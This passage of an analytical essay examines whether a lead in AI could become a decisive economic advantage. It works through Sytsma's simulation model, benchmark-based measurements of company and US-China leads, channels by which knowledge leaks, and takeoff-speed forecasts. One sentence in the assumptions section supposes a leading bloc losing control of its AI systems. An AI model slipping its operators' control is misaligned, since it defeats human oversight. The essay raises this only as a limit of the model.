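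A bloc has a *decisive economic advantage* when feedback has widened its lead so far that the follower can't feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The term covers only economic resources. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could coerce the other or would want to, and he doesn't claim the advantage must last forever.

In a blog post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he applies the idea to DeepSeek, whose R1 model seemed to match American frontier models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. R1 narrowed the gap in capability, but a country with equally good models may still use them less widely and have fewer data centers to run them on.

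### How the gaps affect each other

The model expresses each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. There are four gaps:

- The technology gap (x) is the difference in how productive a unit of labor is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how much AI labor each bloc puts to work.
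- The hardware gap (h) is the difference in the chips, data centers and energy available to run AI.
- The capital gap (k) is the difference in other physical capital per person.

Together they determine the gap in income per person, y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z), where 0.3 is roughly capital's usual share of income. Once the leader's head start has ended, three equations describe how the gaps change:

yearly change in x = λ₁x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

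yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if any)

yearly change in h = μy + λ₃h

The three λ parameters describe how each gap changes on its own. A gap with a negative λ closes, for example because the follower imitates the leader, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. The other parameters link the gaps. A bloc that uses AI widely learns how to improve it (β), better AI gets wider use (ρ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment outruns hardware, the shortage holds deployment back (τ), and the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

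Sytsma simulates two kinds of capital market. With fast adjustment, investment responds immediately to productivity, so k and the income gap both equal x + z. With slow adjustment, the capital gap moves toward the income gap at 7% to 12% a year.

### When a lead widens

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The right side of the second condition measures the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The left side measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps. Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative, so when λ₁ is positive, the left side is negative and the lead widens. But a lead can also widen when λ₁ is negative, if the loop is strong enough. He calls this the development flywheel.

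A hardware shortage changes the second condition to λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ, because the leader can now expand its use of AI only by buying more hardware. In one of his illustrative cases, all three λ parameters are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would widen, since βρ is 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225, but with a shortage it closes, since λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.015 and βμ is 0.01.

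But a shortage doesn't always help the follower. If the leader in this example invests twice as strongly in hardware (μ = 0.1), the comparison becomes 0.0075 against 0.02, and the lead widens again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. The leader's income buys capacity, which improves its technology, which in turn raises its income. The moat can form very slowly. Here the logarithm of the income ratio grows by only 5% a year, so a leader that starts 65% richer needs about 44 years to become 100 times as rich.

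These conditions compare rates, so a faster takeoff doesn't by itself determine whether a gap closes or widens. If every rate in the model were ten times higher, both sides of each inequality would rise a hundredfold, and the same gaps would close or widen in a tenth of the time. But as with slow leaks, a faster takeoff can change the outcome if imitation doesn't speed up as much.

### Whether a technology gap feeds itself

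The most important parameter is λ₁, which is negative when knowledge spreads to the follower faster than the leader's technology helps the leader pull ahead, and positive when a technology gap tends to widen itself. Sytsma lets it range from −0.30 to 0.50. The lower end allows for diffusion about twice as fast as the 15% a year at which economists usually assume research loses its value.

He found no historical precedent for the upper end, so he derived it from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument. They compared the pace of AI software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it. Software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing. In their model, this means that progress would speed up further if AI systems did the research.

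The derivation has four steps:

1. AI software has recently become twice as efficient about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year.
2. Automating AI research might make this three to six times faster. Sytsma takes a factor of 4, which adds three times the old rate.
3. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap.
4. He assumes that a quarter of the speed-up remains with the leader after diffusion and imitation.

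The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

This calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, about 0.5 a year, but the simulations multiply λ₁ by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. When it is 100 times as good, a λ₁ of 0.5 widens the gap at a rate of 2.3 a year, which is a tenfold annual increase in the ratio between the two technologies. The derivation doesn't support a rate that high.

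Later estimates suggest the self-feeding phase could be stronger and shorter than in the model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. In the formula above, a factor of 8 gives a λ₁ of about 1.2. But they give only about a 60% chance that progress then keeps accelerating. They expect software to reach its limits after the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. At three times the recent pace, even 16 years' worth would take just over five years.

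Sytsma instead keeps λ₁ constant for 20 years, which matters a great deal when λ₁ is high. With λ₁ at 0.5 and no other feedback, a technology lead of 13% would grow more than 100-million-fold in ten years. If λ₁ were 1.2 for only two years, the same lead would become fourfold, and diffusion could then reduce it. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would end at a very large but finite size.

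### What the simulations found

Many of these parameters have no reliable estimates, so Sytsma drew their values at random from wide ranges in which every value was equally likely. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for each combination of capital adjustment (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months).

In these simulations, a 24-month head start means that the leader receives an extra boost in technology, deployment and hardware for 24 months, after which the boost fades. The follower is not necessarily 24 months behind. Without feedback or fading, an average boost would put the leader 13% ahead of the follower in each of the three areas after 3 months, and at 2.7 times the follower's level after 24 months.

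| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge whatever the head start, because the equations' conditions for convergence don't include its size or length. The small differences between rows are what one would expect from 500 random draws.

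A longer head start does raise the share of runs that reach a 100-fold income gap, mainly because the gap gets there sooner. Suppose the gap in log income grows by 10% a year. With fast capital, the average 3-month head start leaves the leader about 28% richer, and it takes 29 years to become 100 times as rich. The average 24-month head start leaves it about 7 times as rich, and it takes only 8 years. Both gaps keep widening, but only the second reaches 100-fold within the 20 years simulated.

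A 100-fold gap is extreme. To reach it, a bloc that starts level with its rival must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. If the blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its yearly hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output. The exact cutoff matters little, since lowering it to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

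In around 28% of all runs, the lead widens without reaching 100-fold, and the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these leads as decisive economic advantages because they are growing. But his definition also requires that the follower can't restore the balance in time, and a growing gap doesn't establish that.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ₁. The hardware moat was responsible for the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the development flywheel in only two, because deployment usually grows until it runs short of hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with a self-feeding technology gap and 14.5 years without one.

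### How the chosen ranges shape the results

The simulations draw λ₁ at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, which makes it positive 62.5% of the time. The lead widens whenever λ₁ is positive, so 62.5% of runs should diverge because of λ₁ alone, and at most 37.5% can converge. A different range for λ₁ would have produced different shares.

The simulations are more informative about outcomes at a given λ₁. If the 4,000 draws split as expected, about 2,500 had a positive λ₁, which makes the technology gap feed itself, and 1,500 had a negative one. In that case, about 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold income gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months adds only 16 percentage points with fast capital and 20 with slow. This is good evidence that feedback matters more than the head start, within the ranges and the 20-year period that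 Sytsma chose.

The following table uses these two conditional figures to show how the overall result changes with the forecaster's view of λ₁, assuming that the values within the positive and negative groups stay the same.

| Probability that the technology gap feeds itself | Share of runs reaching a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (the simulations) | 51% |
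| 90% | 70% |

Sytsma says his results are not forecasts. The blog post is less careful and cites the finding that 40% to 60% of simulations reached the threshold as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". Nearly all of those simulations assume a self-reinforcing technology gap, for which he found no precedent.

The 60% chance of acceleration in Davidson and Houlden doesn't justify the 62.5% figure, though the two are close. The 60% applies only once AI has fully automated AI research, and λ₁ is positive only if the leader's acceleration also outweighs what the follower learns from the leader.

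Diffusion could also be much faster than the range for λ₁ allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month through diffusion alone, a rate of about 1.3 a year. That rate comes from fitting a scenario, not from data, and the paper measures capability on a different scale. But if the range for λ₁ extended down to −1.3, only 28% of draws would be positive, and the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap would fall to about a quarter.

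The label "intelligence explosion" makes the 96% figure sound more dramatic than it is, because Sytsma applies it to every run with a positive λ₁. At a λ₁ of 0.01, a technology gap would take about 70 years to double through this feedback alone. He acknowledges that other feedback may contribute to the result in these runs.

### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it acted once the leader was five times as rich. He took the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap, changed some of their parameters at the fivefold point and simulated them again from there.

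He simulated two policies. *Full-stack denial* combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. Its medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04. *Ecosystem containment* uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It weakens the links between technology and deployment but doesn't change λ₁.

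| Policy | 100-fold gap prevented, self-feeding technology | 100-fold gap prevented, no self-feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-feeding technology and 6.9 years without it. The results without self-feeding come from only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large, and it makes sense that buying less hardware would delay a lead more when the lead depends on hardware.

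The finding that policy rarely stops a self-feeding lead depends heavily on how strong the simulated policies are. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so it can make λ₁ negative only if λ₁ started below 0.06. Those values make up 12% of the positive range, and strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 11.5% of runs with a self-feeding lead. Medium and weak denial can reverse 8% and 4% of the range, and they prevented the gap in 6.2% and 3.0% of those runs. The percentages don't match exactly, partly because a policy can also succeed by delaying the gap past year 20, but they suggest that the low success rates mostly reflect how little the policies change λ₁.

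By the formula used for the upper limit, slowing the leader's AI research from four times the old pace to three times would lower λ₁ by about 0.18, three times as much as strong denial does. It is unclear whether a follower could achieve this. The model doesn't cover how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person would impose such controls, or how the leader would retaliate.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the self-feeding runs, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, since strong denial there worked about equally well across the earlier starting points and, at the fivefold point, succeeded three times as often as weak denial. For a lead built on hardware and investment, force seems to matter at least as much as timing, unless the follower can manage only a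 weak response.

### Assumptions about labor, allies and control

The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly. Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, and that it could widen or narrow the gap. If AI labor amounts to a quarter of human labor, 10% more AI labor raises total effective labor by about 2% with perfect substitution. With imperfect substitution (an elasticity of substitution of 2), it raises the total by about 3.3%, because AI labor is worth more when it is scarce. If AI labor is nine times human labor, the same increase adds about 9% with perfect substitution and 7.5% with imperfect substitution.

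The model has no third countries, alliances or trade in goods and services between the blocs. Several followers therefore can't pool their research and markets, which probably biases the results toward divergence. It also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. If the leading bloc lost control of its AI, a 100-fold income gap would be little evidence of who was in charge.

Finally, the bloc that is ahead in technology never starts behind in deployment or hardware in these simulations, whereas real rivals may be ahead in different areas. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates competition between the United States and China and finds that the United States keeps a stable lead while AI assists human workers. Once AI systems produce on their own, growth depends more on their number and capability. China can then narrow the gap and, under some conditions,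 overtake the United States.

The RAND equations allow the same reversal. Suppose the development flywheel is strong and hardware is plentiful (λ₁ and λ₂ are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.9). One bloc's technology is 35% better (a gap of 0.3), but the other bloc is 65% ahead in deployment (a gap of −0.5). The bloc with better technology loses that lead after about nine months and then keeps falling further behind. Strong feedback ensures that one bloc pulls away, but their starting leads determine which one.

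## How large leads are and how fast they disappear

The size of the initial lead has so far been an assumption. Bostrom's example uses six months, Kokotajlo considered a lead of about a year normal, and Sytsma simulated head starts of 3 to 24 months. Since 2023, several companies have released AI models similar enough to compare on the same tests, so there is now some evidence about which of these figures is realistic.

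### Leads between companies

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 took first place on its release in March 2023 and kept it for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models reached first place, and the median one stayed there for about seven weeks. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest, at 98 days.

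These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long a company stays ahead. OpenAI, for example, held first place from June 10 to November 18, 2025, with three different models. A company's time lead depends on how long its rivals take to release something better. The table gives that time for recent leaders, calculated from Epoch's scores as of June 2026.

| Leading model | Release date | First rival model with a higher score | Days until then |
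|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
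| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | None by mid-June | More than 54 |

The median of the six completed leads is nine weeks. Only GPT-4 had anything like the one-year lead that Kokotajlo considered normal.

Many of these leads are too small to be sure of. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, on scores that are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its score is higher by any amount, and it recalculates every score when it adds new data. In scores Epoch published with an analysis a few weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would shorten GPT-5.3 Codex's lead from 70 days to 14.

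Other American companies were much further behind. In mid-June 2026, Google's best model had a score that the leading models had passed four months earlier. The lag was six months for Meta and seven for the Chinese company Alibaba, so on this measure Meta trailed OpenAI by almost as much as Alibaba did. But the order changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a similar index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third in September.

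### The lead of the United States over China

Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months for late 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and keeps some of them private so that developers can't train for them. It estimates each model's overall ability from the tasks the model solves, then looks for an earlier American model of about the same ability. On nine benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's best model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released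 six months earlier.

*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a very different picture from Bloomberg Intelligence, which calculated that the American lead shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October. These percentages are differences in test scores, not in time. The 3% is the gap between DeepSeek's 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Scores bunch together near the top of a scale, so a small difference there can take a long time to close. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points here than Anthropic's did. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

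The gap may not keep shrinking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. He pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on training models on American systems' outputs.

Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

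### The lead over open models

Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the models. The gap between closed and open models therefore roughly limits how far a leading company can be ahead of anyone with such computers, even a government or firm that has never trained a model.

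Epoch AI measured how far the best open model lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the gap would be six months.

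The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months before. On simulated networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. One of these networks requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months is therefore a range across two kinds of test, not a margin of error. The lag is longer on the simulated networks, which more closely resemble a real attack, but AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks.

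AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it found the gap narrowing while Epoch found it widening slightly. An earlier estimate in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on other groups' data, was 4 to 8 months. These studies measure different skills, and a change of a month or two is probably too small for either method to detect reliably.

### Why the measured leads may be too small

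All of these comparisons use release dates, but a company may finish a model long before it lets the public use it. The actual lead is

actual lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. If the measured lead is four months, the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the actual lead is six months. Chinese developers that publish their weights quickly would have short delays, so the American lead is probably longer than it looks.

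Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models at the end of May 2026, for example, would have considerably underestimated its capabilities. In April, the company had limited Claude Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. CAISI tested the model alongside Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public on May 28. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80.1 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, the scores were 57.2 and 38.1.

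Anthropic's hidden advantage over OpenAI was less consistent. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, nearly matched Mythos Preview at rewriting programs, scoring 78.0 on PortBench, but was well behind at building attacks, scoring only 40.7 on ExploitBench.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between the best models once those models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI notes that this saturation tends to happen within one to three years. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test matters.

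| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The two models look equal on the mathematics test, but on PortBench one scores almost twice as high as the other. An index that combines many tests makes the measured gap depend less on the choice of test, especially if its makers keep adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new, harder benchmark, MirrorCode, in which models rebuild entire programs and the best score so far is 56%.

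Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could lead it to overestimate some models. Open models in particular tend to do worse on private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### The larger gap in computing power

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power grows fivefold each year, the rate given by the website Globaia, a 16-fold lead equals about 21 months of growth, which is about three times China's lag in released models.

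One reason for the difference is that catching up takes much less computing power than leading. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which had reached nearly the same score eight months earlier. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers benefit from better methods that others have developed in the meantime.

A lead in computing power could matter more once AI systems do the research, because the number of automated researchers a project can run depends on its chips. Two countries whose models are half a year apart in quality might then have very different numbers of automated researchers. That ratio need not match the 16-to-1 American lead in computing power, since some models need less computing power to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2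 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although prices don't measure computing power exactly. The American total is also split among several competing companies, so none of them has 16 times China's supply.

### The argument that advantages evaporate

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year.

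This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and, in 2024, almost 12 times its private investment in AI. Abiri attributes this partly to falling costs. The price of running AI fell by a factor of 280 in two years, and training a model as good as GPT-3 cost about a tenth as much in 2022 as in 2020. He also doubts that export controls can preserve a lead. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation at affected firms.

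Rivals do soon match any particular achievement, as Abiri says, but the time lag between American and Chinese models has not collapsed along with the gap in their scores. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and was still about six and a half months in late 2026. By the time Chinese developers match an American model, American companies have usually released a better one. A country can therefore lose each advantage within months and still stay ahead for years, and whoever is ahead when takeoff begins can use that lead.

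A second reply is that this diffusion took place while the leading companies were selling their best models and publishing some of their research. If AI systems did the research inside a company that kept the results to itself, followers would have much less to learn from. Abiri's figures for the spread of knowledge cover 2022 to early 2025, so they can't rule this out.

Some evidence weighs against that reply. The leading American companies already keep so much of their work secret that Epoch can only speculate about the computing power behind GPT-5, yet the lag behind them has stayed at about half a year. That suggests followers don't need detailed papers from the leader. But followers could still use the leader's products, so their performance doesn't show how they would do without that access.

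Mythos Preview offers a limited test, because most rivals could not buy access to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models. AISI had already warned that the short lag it measured for earlier models didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. Three months is too short to draw a conclusion, since a lag of six or seven months would have been normal anyway.

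### How fast knowledge leaks, and what would stop it

**Publication** is the fastest channel, since rivals can read a paper or download a model the day it appears, though they may need months to use it. According to Abiri, developers openly released 65.7% of the foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) of 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. Most of these were not frontier models, so the share overstates how much the leaders released. A leader can close this channel at once by keeping its results internal, and it could still use whatever its rivals publish, as in Kokotajlo's toy model of public and hoarded ideas.

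**Training on a competitor's outputs**, usually called distillation, can begin as soon as the competitor sells access to its model. No one has directly measured how much time this saves. If the distillation crackdown and the chip controls together widened the US–China gap from six and a half months to the nine that Ahmed considers possible, distillation would account for at most the added two and a half months.

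A distilled model may also lack some of the original's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building attacks. Perhaps the American models refused to give the relevant answers, so there was nothing to imitate. Automating AI research would probably speed up distillation, because AI systems could choose the questions and check the answers. But followers can copy only the models the leader sells, so the leader could limit them to older models, or stop distillation by selling nothing.

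**Product sales** also let a rival's engineers use the leader's AI for their own research. This matters little while AI helps researchers only modestly, but it matters much more once AI can do most of the research. If the leader sells its best system and that system makes research ten times faster, a customer with enough computing power gets much of the same speedup.

Chip sales work in a similar way, and 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese companies could not have kept up without American help. Davidson's argument about robots and foreign factories concerns the same channel. A leader can refuse to sell, but it would give up considerable revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies, and they would lose much of that advantage if they kept their best systems to themselves.

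**Staff movement** leaks secrets at a rate that depends on how often people change jobs. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. At that rate, the chance that everyone who knows a secret will still be there after three months is about 36% if ten people know it and about 74% if three do. These figures exaggerate the leakage, since many leavers don't join a competitor and frontier researchers may change jobs less often. Abiri also reports that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, but that doesn't show how many of them move between American and Chinese companies, or how often.

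As Kokotajlo argued, this channel would matter less if AI systems took over the research, because fewer people would know the secrets. Their knowledge would also go out of date sooner.

**Theft** is rarer but can erase a lead almost immediately. Abiri gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights leaked in March 2023 and became the basis for many other models. That year, a hacker also stole internal details about AI work at OpenAI, but the public didn't learn of the theft until July 2024. Abiri also mentions hundreds of thousands of stolen ChatGPT logins, but these are much less relevant, because a customer's password may expose private conversations but not how to build the model.

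Automation would leave fewer people to bribe, but AI systems may become both more valuable to steal and more capable of carrying out thefts. A thief who copied the weights of an automated researcher could use them to continue the research, given enough chips. If the risk of theft per year stayed constant, a shorter takeoff would help the leader. For example, if we assume a 20% annual risk purely for illustration, the chance of a theft is about 11% over six months and 67% over five years.

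A leader that kept its research internal and sold nothing would close the channels that now visibly spread the most knowledge. It could still lose knowledge through departing staff and theft, and nobody knows how much spreads through undetected theft.

### Which initial leads are plausible

The ranges below are rough judgments based on these measurements, with some allowance for unreleased models. They assume that takeoff begins while companies still release and sell models much as they do now.

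| Leader and follower | Short lead | Central estimate | Long lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company and nearest rival company | Almost none | 2–3 months | 6 months |
| United States and China | 4 months | 7–8 months | 14 months |

Bostrom's six-month lead is thus realistic for a country but long for a company. A company could still have a longer lead than usual, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. That model was one of 18 that held first place between March 2023 and June 2026, but it led on about 30% of the days. If takeoff could begin on any day, it is more likely to begin during a long lead than the rarity of such leads suggests.

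The measurements also don't show how far ahead a company is in automating AI research. A company two months ahead on general tests could have a larger lead in that area, or be behind. There are no comparable data for a secret government project, which might draw on several companies' knowledge without releasing anything for outsiders to test.

The largest gap in the evidence is what would happen to leads after the leader stopped selling. Followers would keep what they already knew and could still share discoveries with one another. But they would have to do more of the research themselves, and China has far fewer chips for it. Its lag might then grow from about seven months toward 21 months, which is how far it trails in computing power, although a better method or a successful theft could prevent that.

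## How long takeoff might last

A seven-month lead would cover more than half of a one-year takeoff but only a small part of a ten-year one. Forecasts of how long takeoff will last range from a few months to many years, partly because forecasters define its start and end differently.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is near the fast end. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, as Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The same group has since built a more careful model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which usually gives slower takeoffs. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance that the same step takes less than one year and a 43% chance of less than three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because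 the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

Davidson and Houlden start measuring later, when AI has fully automated AI research, and they estimate the amount of progress rather than the time to reach a milestone. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These figures don't conflict with Lifland's, since AI could advance by five years' worth of progress in one year and still fall short of superintelligence.

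### The break-even point

Much of the spread comes from the relative size of two effects. When AI systems do the research, better AI means more research each month. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger than the second.

Suppose that AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research the AI does in a month. The first doubling takes one month. If each doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, the second takes 0.9 months and the third 0.81. If each needs 2.2 times as much, the second takes 1.1 months and the third 1.21.

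| Research each doubling needs, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 12 days | 6.5 months |
| 2 times (break-even) | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2.2 times | 2.4 months | 16 months |

Economists often express this as a return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, and break-even is at r = 1. The first and last rows of the table correspond to r of about 1.18 and 0.88.

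If r is close to break-even, which side it falls on makes only a moderate difference. Over the first ten doublings, a fair range of values gives something between fizzling out and running away, although Yudkowsky's prediction that the loop would do one or the other holds for an endless series. The difference is much larger across the range Davidson and Houlden use for r, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. In the example above, ten doublings would take two and a half months at 3.6 and about 1,500 years at 0.4, unless computing power grew.

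History suggests that ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing steadily. AI could differ because its output, unlike better seeds, also adds to the research workforce.

### What the forecasting models add

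Davidson and Houlden combine r with the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. The last input is especially speculative. They based it on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and one of the two researchers later agreed in a comment that the true uncertainty is much wider than their simulations allow. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

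The AI Futures Project focuses on *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as quickly as the forecast behind *AI 2027* assumed. The 38% is lower than Davidson and Houlden's roughly 60% chance of acceleration, but it leaves out better coding and growth in computing power, which also speed up takeoff in the project's model.

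The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) accounts for a delay that the earlier version missed, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. A better training method helps only after the developer has trained a new model with it. The update also estimates that AI has advanced 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. AI that can replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. One of the forecasters is more cautious and gives such AI a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

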